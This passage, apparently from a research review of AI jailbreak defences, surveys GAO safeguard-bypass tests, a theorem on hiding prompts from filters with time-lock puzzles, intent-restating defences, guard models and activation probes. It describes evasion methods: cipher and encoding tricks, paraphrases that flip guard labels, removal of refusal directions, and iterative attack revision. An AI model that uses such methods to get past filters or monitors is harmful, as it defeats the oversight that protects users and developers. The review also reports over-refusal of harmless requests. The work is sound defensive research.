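In every test, the safeguards reacted to the harmful purpose at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, and the investigators then got around them with common techniques. These tests therefore differ from an experiment with single disguised requests. A system that recognises a purpose in one message and then judges a later message on its own does not use its best evidence. This supports letting a filter see at least the rest of the conversation, though GAO did not test which signals would have stopped its investigators.

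*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a letter from OpenAI to GAO, in which the company said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. This fits the view that each answer can look acceptable even when the answers together are useful to an attacker. Those three responses may also have contained most of what mattered.

The tests can't support a comparison between companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO investigators tested each chatbot once, assigned it at random to one of two scenarios, and did not disclose which scenario produced which result. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO withheld its methods to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether joking or any other change of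 tone played a part. All four attempts succeeded, which shows that a determined person could get through the safeguards of widely used products in 2026, but the tests don't measure how often an average person would.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Even when harmful and harmless requests differ, finding the difference may take more computation than a filter can afford. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can separate the two. Their theorem rests on five conditions:

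- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model runs for time *t*, the filter runs for less than about *t* raised to some fixed power below 1.
- The filter's designers can question the model and train on its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
- Harmless prompts are varied, so that a great many different ones are plausible.
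- Certain cryptographic tools exist, namely time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely assume that they do, but nobody has proved it.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose.

A *time-lock puzzle* is a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. The classic version, from 1996, hides the message behind the number

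$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where *p* and *q* are large secret primes, *r* is a random number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows only *r* and *n* has to square *r* and reduce the result *t* times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut, first reducing the exponent:

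$$e=2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1),\qquad s=r^e\bmod n$$

If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

The proof uses this difference to hide one prompt inside another. A language model writes text by choosing randomly among likely next words. Ball and colleagues replace the random choices behind a harmless prompt with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, both of which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt still reads like any other harmless one. Their specially constructed model recovers these choices from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter with too little time to solve the puzzle can do almost no better than guess. In terms of the earlier inequality, the two sets of prompts differ, but the left-hand side is still close to zero for a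 fast filter.

The result also holds for filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them, provided the edits leave the hidden message intact. Another theorem covers filters on the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It relies on a kind of harm that takes far more computation to recognise than either the filter or the model can perform.

### What the theorem means for real models

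The most obvious objection is that nobody would build a model that searches its prompts for locked messages. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work without knowing what is inside the model, so a single model that defeats every fast filter rules out a general guarantee. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), adds that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real ones. Its example is a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain, in which attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical.

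That answer is fair if the question is whether filters can be guaranteed to work, but it has little bearing on how well they work with the models people use. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Gluch himself, states explicitly that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack. The user and the model need no shared secret, but someone must have built the model to cooperate.

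Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that a much weaker filter can fail, not whether an equally powerful one would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that even an equally powerful filter might be vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it.

The paper's experiments are also only loosely connected to the proof. Two small guard models, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 published jailbreak prompts. When Ball and colleagues put the prompts into simple encodings, the larger guard let through between 66% and 88%. These encodings take very little work to undo, so the guard probably failed because it hadn't learned to read them, not because it lacked the time. The full-sized models in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which were told to look for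 disguised requests, let through only about 16% of requests in a cipher. The prompts were different, but the contrast suggests that some of the weakness of small filters can be fixed.

Xu and colleagues' filter was as powerful as the model behind it, so the theorem can't explain why the filter passed so many historical questions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a request that is framed as a joke but stated openly. A filter can read such a request without solving anything, and it fails only if it gives the tone too much weight.

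## Restating a request plainly before deciding

A system that gives too much weight to a joking or frightened tone might do better if the tone were removed first. Several defences therefore restate a request in plain words before the system decides whether to answer it. They differ in which model restates the request and in whether the model that answers sees the plain version, the original or both.

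### Rewriting the request in a neutral tone

The simplest version is *style neutralisation*, which Panda and Rai tested as a remedy for the eleven tones in their study. A second model, GPT-4.1, rewrites each message in a neutral tone while trying to keep its meaning, and the chatbot receives only the rewritten message. The method relies on the chatbot to refuse harmful requests once they sound like the ones in its safety training, because the rewriting step doesn't block any requests itself.

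Panda and Rai applied it to the requests that GPT-4.1 had earlier reworded in the eleven tones. On HarmBench, the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original requests. Averaging the published figures for all sixteen models gives this:

| Test set | Original requests | Reworded in eleven tones | After neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
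| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

In the HarmBench row, the method seems to remove tone and little else, because the rate returns almost to where it started. It seems to remove more in the JailbreakHub row, where the neutralised requests drew far fewer unsafe answers than the originals on all sixteen models, even though nobody had added a tone to the originals. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of the original requests and 7.0% of the neutralised ones.

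So the rewriting must have removed more than tone. JailbreakHub's originals are jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and they can contain tricks of their own. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep its versions short and natural, so it probably dropped many of those tricks. A developer would welcome this, but it weakens Panda and Rai's claim that the results are causal evidence for the effect of style. To support that claim, they would need a control in which GPT-4.1 rephrased the requests just as freely but kept the tone.

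Some of the fall may also come from how successes were counted, if one successful attempt out of eleven was enough. Neutralising eleven versions of the same request should produce eleven similar texts, so an attacker would lose most of the benefit of the extra attempts, whatever the effect of tone. GPT-4.1 was also undoing its own rewording, which may be easier than undoing a person's.

Neutralisation does less to remove the reasons people give for asking. In the worked example included with GPT-4.1's instructions, the neutral version drops the user's worried tone but keeps a made-up excuse and spells it out more fully. Invented scenarios often got past Xu and colleagues' motive filter, and retelling a scenario neutrally leaves it in place.

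Having a model reword harmful requests could also help attackers. When Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 reword such requests to remove trigger cues, models answered far more of them. Panda and Rai aimed to remove only tone, but a rewriter could have the same effect if it also removed an alarming word. The HarmBench results show little sign of this. The neutralised requests did slightly better than the originals on eleven of the sixteen models, usually by three points or less.

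### Training a model to state the purpose first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained the answering model itself to write down what a message is for before replying to it. They call the method Intent-FT, where FT stands for fine-tuning. For a message *q*, a stated intent *i* and an answer *a*, the model's output has the probability

$$p(i,a\mid q)=p(i\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,i)$$

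The first factor describes how well the model works out the purpose of a request, the second describes what the model does after stating a purpose, and a defence can fail at either step.

The small training set had 100 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that pairs disguised requests with plain versions. A larger teacher model saw both versions, explained how the disguised one led to the plain one, and then wrote a safe reply. The set also included 500 harmless requests, and the teacher stated their purposes too. Yeo and colleagues kept labels such as "safe" and "harmful" out of the statements, because a wrong label could make the model refuse a harmless request. In use, the system ends every message with a marker that makes the model begin by stating the request's purpose.

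They tested five attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 scored it 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. The table shows the attack success rate before and after Intent-FT. Two of the attacks were impossible or impractical on GPT-4.1 mini, which is available only through OpenAI.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
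| Another model keeps revising the request | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| Fixed fictional story | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| Fixed template with an optimised ending | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | |
| Further training on harmful examples | 71% → 0% | 70% → 0% | |

The strict standard does not count some partial failures. Under the first attack, GPT-4.1 mini's answers still averaged 6.5 out of 10 after Intent-FT. Forty of them scored 10, so the other sixty must have averaged about 4.

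Ordinary safety training on plain harmful requests did almost nothing against the first attack, which still succeeded at least 96% of the time on all three models. That training lacked both disguised requests and statements of purpose, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A follow-up experiment better isolates the effect of the statements. Yeo and colleagues took successful attacks on the untrained models and added the statements of purpose that the Intent-FT models had written. Many of the attacks then failed on Llama and nearly all failed on GPT-4.1 mini, but fewer failed on Qwen. A correct statement of purpose evidently helps even a model that wasn't trained to use one.

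When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the 500 harmless examples, it learned to state the purpose of a request but remained easy to attack. Its resistance improved as they added disguised harmful requests to the training data, and 60 of them gave strong protection.

Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest after Intent-FT than before it, while ordinary safety training made them refuse more. One question was how to "smash" an exam. The Intent-FT model correctly interpreted this as wanting to do well, whereas models with other defences refused or treated it as possible cheating. Scores on three reasoning tests changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points.

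### Testing each purpose for a refusal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, do without training. SAID, short for Safety-Aware Intent Defense, works through the ordinary chat interface and uses the chatbot to check its own input:

1. The model summarises what the user wants in one sentence, ignoring stories, examples and formatting. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it and the model summarises each part.
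2. SAID puts a short fixed opening in front of each summarised purpose and sends it to the model as a new message.
3. A list of common refusal phrases checks each reply. If the model refused any of the purposes, SAID rejects the original message. If it refused none, the model answers the original.

For purposes *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and an opening *π*, the decision is

$$D=\max_{1\le i\le k} R\big(M(\pi\oplus s_i)\big)$$

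where *M* is the model, ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and *R* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. SAID rejects the message when *D* is 1.

Although this defence is meant to work regardless of style, its results depend a good deal on how its own test messages open. Chen and colleagues generated 50 candidate openings and chose, for each model, the one that made it refuse the most harmful requests while keeping its handling of harmless ones above a minimum standard. On the Guanaco model, "Can I" worked well. A longer, more polite opening led the model to refuse far fewer harmful requests, and one about feeling sad made it handle harmless requests worse.

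Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of attack on four open models from 2023. They compared SAID with Intention Analysis, a 2024 method by Yuqi Zhang and others that instructs a model, without further training, to identify a request's purpose with safety in mind and then respond. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 5, with lower scores better for harm and higher scores better for usefulness on ordinary requests.

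| Model | Harm: no defence | Intention Analysis | SAID | Usefulness: no defence | Intention Analysis | SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco 13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 |

The two methods were about equally safe except on Guanaco, and differed mainly in usefulness. Intention Analysis reminds the model about safety every time, which probably makes it cautious about everything. SAID asks for a summary without mentioning harm, and it sends any message that passes the test to the model unchanged.

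The rule that one refusal is enough suits attackers who bury a harmful request in a long message, but it makes long harmless messages riskier too. If the model wrongly refuses each harmless purpose with probability *ε*, and the errors are independent, SAID rejects a message with *k* purposes with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

An error rate of 2% per purpose becomes almost 10% for a message with five purposes. SAID also inherits any over-refusal in the model it protects. If that model refuses because of single words, as Llama 2 did, a one-sentence summary can make over-refusal worse by keeping the alarming word and dropping the sentence that explained it. Chen and colleagues tested SAID on everyday requests, which would rarely reveal this problem.

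### Voting on the intent

In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an intent analyser to compare with their own defence, which sends attackers fake answers that look like successful jailbreaks. The analyser resembles the direct scoring of motive that Xu and colleagues tested, but it reads the whole conversation and decides by vote. A model states the underlying purpose, gives reasons and labels the request malicious or benign. If neither label leads by at least two votes, the analyser submits the request again with the competing reasons.

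The analyser helped much less than Intent-FT or SAID did in their own tests, but it faced stronger attacks. Zhao and colleagues used one automated attack that varies a single message and another that uses a planned conversation. On GPT-4.1 mini, the analyser cut the average success rate across four test sets from 87% to 55% for the single-message attack and from 91% to 66% for the conversational attack. In a larger test, with 3,817 requests to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the conversational attack succeeded 88.7% of the time without the analyser and 86.6% with it.

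Attackers can learn from a refusal what to change. Zhao and colleagues followed 100 attacks on an input filter in which another model revised the request after each failure. Only 12% had succeeded at the first attempt and 36% by the third, but all had succeeded by the fifth. The sample appears to include only attacks that eventually worked, so the final 100% isn't informative. Still, a test with one attempt per request would have missed most of these successes.

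### Cost, delay and harmless requests

| Method | Extra work for each message | Test on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Style neutralisation | A second model rewrites the message | None |
| Intent-FT | The model writes a short statement before its answer | Fewer refusals on XSTest for two of three models |
| SAID | The model writes a summary and answers one test message per purpose | Usefulness fell by 0.03 to 0.27 points out of 5 |
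| Voting analyser | A second model casts at least two votes | None for the analyser alone |

Intent-FT probably takes the least compute to run, since it needs no second call to a model, but a developer has to retrain the model first. The other three can protect a model that the developer can't change.

SAID raised the average time per token by 4% to 34%, while Intention Analysis roughly doubled it. These averages understate the wait before the first word because they spread the extra time over the whole answer, although the model has to finish the summary and the test messages before it starts answering. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru would notice this wait more than someone who asks for an essay. Style neutralisation also has to finish before the answer can start, and it takes longer for longer messages.

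Zhao and colleagues report that an input filter reads 267 extra tokens and writes two. Two tokens are enough for a verdict, but the full analyser also has to give reasons and take several votes, so it must use more tokens. Yeo and colleagues suggest using a lightweight classifier to decide which messages need a statement of purpose. That would save time on ordinary traffic, but a disguised request that fooled the classifier would skip the check.

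### When the restatement is wrong

A model that restates a request can mistake the user's cover story for their real purpose. Yeo and colleagues give an example in which a model using Intention Analysis was sent a harmful request framed as help for a novelist. It described the intent as getting help with a novel, promised to respect ethical and legal limits, and then supplied the harmful instructions. A model can also mistake the subject of a message for the task. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes a user who asked a model to repeat a passage about abolishing all borders. A plain intent extractor described the user's goal as uniting the world by abolishing borders, while a corrected one identified that the user wanted the passage repeated.

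The effect of a mistaken restatement depends on how the method uses it. With style neutralisation, the chatbot receives only the rewritten message, so it can't respond to anything the rewriter left out. SAID falls back on the original message and whatever resistance the model already had. In Intent-FT, the restatement becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one that wrongly describes the intent as innocent may make a helpful answer more likely.

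In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SENTINEL, a system that compares the request with the answer as the model writes it and treats the parts that match in meaning as the purpose. This evidence is harder to fake because, even if an attacker disguises the request, a useful answer still has to be about what the attacker wants. The researchers tested SENTINEL against attacks that had full access to a Vicuna 7B model and tried to disrupt the matching. Attacks that hid the purpose tended to produce off-topic answers or gibberish, while those that kept the answers on topic exposed the purpose. The attack success rate stayed between 3% and 7%.

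But SENTINEL also made models refuse more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the refusal rate for these questions rose from 15.8% to 34.0% with Llama 2 7B and from 1.7% to 24.7% with a Mistral model.

### Knowing the purpose and acting on it

A correct restatement helps only if the model acts on it. Yeo and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmful examples. With Intention Analysis, the model could still describe a request as harmful, but it then answered anyway.

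Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, found a similar gap. They trained three small reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions derived from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum, and then gave them ordinary safety training. The questions contain false premises, odd logic and wordplay. One example is whether a wallet that gets lighter after shopping has made its owner healthier. Adding the trick questions lowered the attack success rate by an average of 12 percentage points across nine comparisons with safety training alone. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by 0.8 to 2 points.

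The researchers then examined the models' written reasoning on disguised harmful requests. The share of cases in which a model correctly identified the task changed by less than two percentage points, while the share in which a safety rule determined the model's decision before it began planning a harmful answer rose by 14 to 16 points. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in the second factor of the earlier formula. Each training run was done only once, and some of the gain may have come from the trick questions that concerned safety, which were about 1% of the total. But the result suggests that a better summary of the request would not have helped these models much.

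### A joking request in SAID

None of these studies reports results for joking requests. The trick questions used as training material are the closest thing to them. We can still infer where a joke might cause trouble.

A user might joke that they have murdered a fern and ask where to dispose of the body. SAID first has the model summarise the request. A good summary would be "how to dispose of a dead fern". The model should not refuse this with "Can I" in front, so it would go on to answer the original joking message. However, the summariser is instructed to ignore background stories, and the fern appears only in the opening sentence, which looks like background. If the summary were "how to dispose of a body", the model would probably refuse it, and SAID would reject a harmless question about a dead plant.

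A harmful request in a joking frame should often be easier to restate plainly, because the frames that Cisneros-Velarde tested left the request intact. A summary without the joke would be close to the plain request, and Gemma 3 27B gave an unsafe answer to only 0.19% of the plain AdvBench requests. But the summary might describe the joke instead, as in "The user wants something funny." That may be true, and a model would have no reason to refuse it. SAID would then pass the original request to Gemma, which gave unsafe answers to 56.54% of the AdvBench requests in the most effective joking frame.

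Suppose the summariser makes that mistake for a share *m* of the requests, and that the mistakes are unrelated to which requests Gemma would answer. The ASR would then be at most about

$$56.54m+0.19(1-m)$$

percent. If *m* were 10%, the ASR would be nearly 6%, compared with 56.54% without SAID. Nobody has measured *m*. Doing so would only require collecting summaries of joking requests and having people check them, and the same exercise with harmless jokes would show how often the fern goes missing.

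## Guard models and probes of a model's internal state

Restating a request takes extra writing before every answer. A guard model is quicker because it only has to read the text and return a score. The motive filters that Xu and colleagues tested were ordinary chatbots with written instructions, whereas developers train a guard model on examples that already carry a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". In a common design, the guard replies with one of those two words, and the probabilities it gives them determine the score:

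$$p=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{safe})+P(\text{unsafe})}$$

The system blocks texts that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it blocks a text that scores 0.49 and passes one that scores 0.51. A higher threshold blocks more harmful texts, but also more harmless ones.

### Paraphrases that change the label

A guard model should give the same label to two texts with the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six open guard models (two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma). They paraphrased model-written answers rather than user requests, though guards that screen requests could also change their labels when only the wording changes. They used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to write the paraphrases and filter out those it classified as changing the meaning. An answer counted as a *label flip* if the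 guard's score for at least one paraphrase was on the opposite side of the 0.5 threshold from its score for the original.

Rewording flipped a guard's verdict less than 1% of the time for answers the guard had scored as clearly safe (0.75 or higher). For answers scored as clearly unsafe (0.25 or lower), it flipped the verdict 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the guard, so rewording often got an unsafe answer through. For answers in between, the rate was 24% to 83%.

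These figures probably overstate the problem. A single flip is enough to count, so the rate rises with the number of paraphrases, much as the results for the eleven tones did. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest there were few clearly unsafe answers to begin with.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The difference was reasonable, because the original could be about immigrants and the paraphrase sounds like advice on office security. When Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were ones that people had rated as very similar. Keeping only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%.

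### Training a guard to be consistent

Their remedy needs no human labels. For each answer, the guard scores all *n* paraphrases, the method picks one target score for the whole set, and training moves every score towards it by minimising

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat p\rvert$$

where *p*ᵢ is the score of paraphrase *i* and *p̂* is the target. The choice of target matters a good deal. Using the average score pushed the guards towards calling everything safe, which is perfectly consistent and useless, and their accuracy fell.

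Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and check whether a few outliers skew the distribution. They set the target at the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, at the 75th if a few look much less safe, and otherwise at the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution.

After this training, the average flip rate fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human labels, changed by between −0.1 and +3.3 percentage points. The method teaches a guard to give reworded answers the same label, but that label can still be wrong. Both ShieldGemma models still labelled slightly fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

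The test closest to joking used four styles absent from the training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table shows flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | Clearly unsafe answers | Clearly safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.8% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
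| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.5% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

After training, all six guards were better at recognising unsafe answers in an unfamiliar style, but three were also more likely to flag safe ones. Even before training, the guards' verdicts on clearly safe answers changed far more often in these styles than in ordinary paraphrases, so a guard may well block a harmless answer because it is written in a pirate's voice.

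Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard on requests instead, using disguised versions of both harmful and harmless ones. It caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for the guard they started from. An early version missed 54% of harmful requests in disguises excluded from training, and a late version missed 26%. The finished guard let through 80% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, but only 59% when the researchers left the harmless requests undisguised in training. A developer who adds harmful jokes to a guard's training data should therefore add harmless jokes as well.

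### The refusal direction

A guard model sees only text. Someone with access to a model's weights can also look at its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that they could largely control refusal in open models through a single direction in these activations. The *refusal direction* is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones:

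$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Here *H* is a set of harmful prompts, *B* is a set of harmless ones, and *h*(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Adding *r* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

Later work found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three open models. Some refusals concerned harm, such as hate speech, and others concerned incomplete questions or tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma 2 9B had almost the same effect. The model refused at least 92% of the requests it should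 refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones.

The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One produced remarks about not being human, and another produced moral objections. Similarly, in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), adding a direction to Gemma 2 9B changed its refusals from talk about being a language model to talk about harm. Both findings concern the register of the refusal, not the register of the request.

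Joad and colleagues also tried removing directions from Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a single category reversed at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, but removing one computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed 81%. They conclude that the different kinds of refusal have a common core, with additions for particular subjects and styles.

### Recognising harm without refusing

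A model can also represent harm separately from refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two were nearly perpendicular, so a prompt could activate one without the other. Three known types of jailbreak did this in different ways:

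| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The middle row doesn't quite fit this account, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. The two directions evidently don't determine everything the model does.

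Chua and colleagues didn't test jokes, but measuring the same two signals, for harm and for refusal, might show how joking requests work. If they work through mismatched generalisation, the model should fail to detect the harm, whereas under competing objectives it should detect the harm and answer anyway. A harm signal with a suppressed refusal signal seems likelier, because the joking frames that Cisneros-Velarde tested left the request intact, as a persona usually does.

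They did find that the harm signal returned while the model was writing a harmful answer, although more weakly for requests hidden in code. Their defence trains the model so that both signals appear together. For a harmful prompt, it minimises

$$L=\max(0,\,m-c_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-c_{\text{ref}})$$

where each *c* is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and one of the two directions, and *m* is the level that both should reach. For a harmless prompt, the training pushes both similarities down to zero or below. It applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, which gives the model a second chance to recognise harm that it missed in the request. Across four types of attack, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5 7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before.

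Other studies also separate what a model represents internally from what makes it refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes a refusal in its late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions. This separation would allow a model to detect harm equally well in several languages but refuse more often in some than in others.

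*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that OLMo 3 7B formed its representation of right and wrong during pretraining, whereas its refusal direction came mostly from later training. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but hardly affected the model's moral judgements. Swapping parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs showed that refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, and that about three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the model's representation of morality.

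A model like this could recognize that a joking request is wrong and still answer it, if the joke weakened that one signal. But the result comes from a single model. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on broader moral content when it refused, and the results for a Qwen model were unclear.

### Internal features for informal speech

If models represent informality internally, researchers might be able to see whether informality weakens refusal. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 9B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a dictionary of 131,072. Many of these features correspond to ideas a person can recognise.

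They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian containing words with both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire", for example, can describe a burning building or an excellent film. For each feature *i*, they compared how often it was active on the word in each sense:

$$d_i=\frac{\text{slang uses with feature } i \text{ active}}{\text{all slang uses}}-\frac{\text{literal uses with feature } i \text{ active}}{\text{all literal uses}}$$

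Because the word was the same in both cases, its spelling or rarity couldn't explain a high value. Most features with the highest values were specific to one language, but ten features at layer 20 ranked in the top 100 for all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven.

Strengthening the ten features made Gemma write less formally in all nine languages tested, including six that were not used to find them. In those six, average formality fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. The features may capture more than informality, since the slang and literal senses of a word often also differ in mood and subject.

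Kialy and colleagues mention the worry that casual phrasing could hide a harmful purpose, but they didn't test refusal. The closest evidence of a link between casual phrasing and refusal comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that words naming a tone or style tended to shift a model's internal signal away from refusal. However, they tested single words that name a style, not text written in that style, and they used different models from Kialy and colleagues.

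It should be fairly easy to test directly whether strengthening the informal features changes the refusal signal, because Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions in the same Gemma model at the same layer. Even a clear effect would apply only to slang, since jokes can also be formal. Finding features for humour would take a separate set of examples.

### Probes that learn shortcuts

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. The model has already computed these activations, so a probe adds very little computation. Researchers have often reported near-perfect accuracy, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this depended on testing the probes on the same kind of data they were trained on.

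On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions and one set of ordinary instructions was 100% accurate on new examples from the same two sets, but it caught only 21.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 16.5% of those in HarmBench. A probe trained on a different set of harmful questions caught 1.2% of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on new examples from their training sets, so high accuracy on such examples doesn't show that a probe has detected anything deeper than wording.

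The probes had learned to recognize typical phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. Wang and colleagues tested them by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In their main comparison, covering three models, the probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless questions, the probes labelled at least 83% of them correctly. The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

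This is a serious problem for these probes, but it doesn't show that the models lack a usable representation of harm. The training data paired harmful questions with general instructions, so sentence form was often enough to distinguish them. Training on matched pairs that differ only in purpose would remove that shortcut. The pairs would need to include harmful and harmless jokes, because a probe that relies on typical phrasing has little evidence to use when a request is made as a joke.

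### AUROC and realistic thresholds

Studies of detectors often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Campbell and colleagues called AUC. Here, it is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful message a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures how well the detector ranks messages, not how it performs at any particular threshold.

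Suppose a detector scores every disguised request above 94% of harmless messages and below the other 6%. Its AUROC is 0.94, which is high. But if the operator can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless messages, the threshold will be above every disguised request's score, and the detector will catch none of them.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found very similar cases. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals against twelve families of published jailbreaks, on four models released in 2023 and 2024. They set the threshold at the score that only 5% or 1% of a collection of harmless messages exceeded.

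That method works only if the collection resembles what users send. With thresholds based on Dolly, a tidy set of written instructions, one detector's nominal 5% false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 27% on real user messages. The table gives the results for a plain linear probe, with catch rates averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | AUROC | Caught, Dolly threshold | Real messages wrongly flagged, Dolly threshold | Caught, real-user threshold (5%) | Caught, real-user threshold (1%) |
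|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 95.4% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 88.0% | 12.4% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 76.5% | 16.6% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 76.5% | 16.4% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

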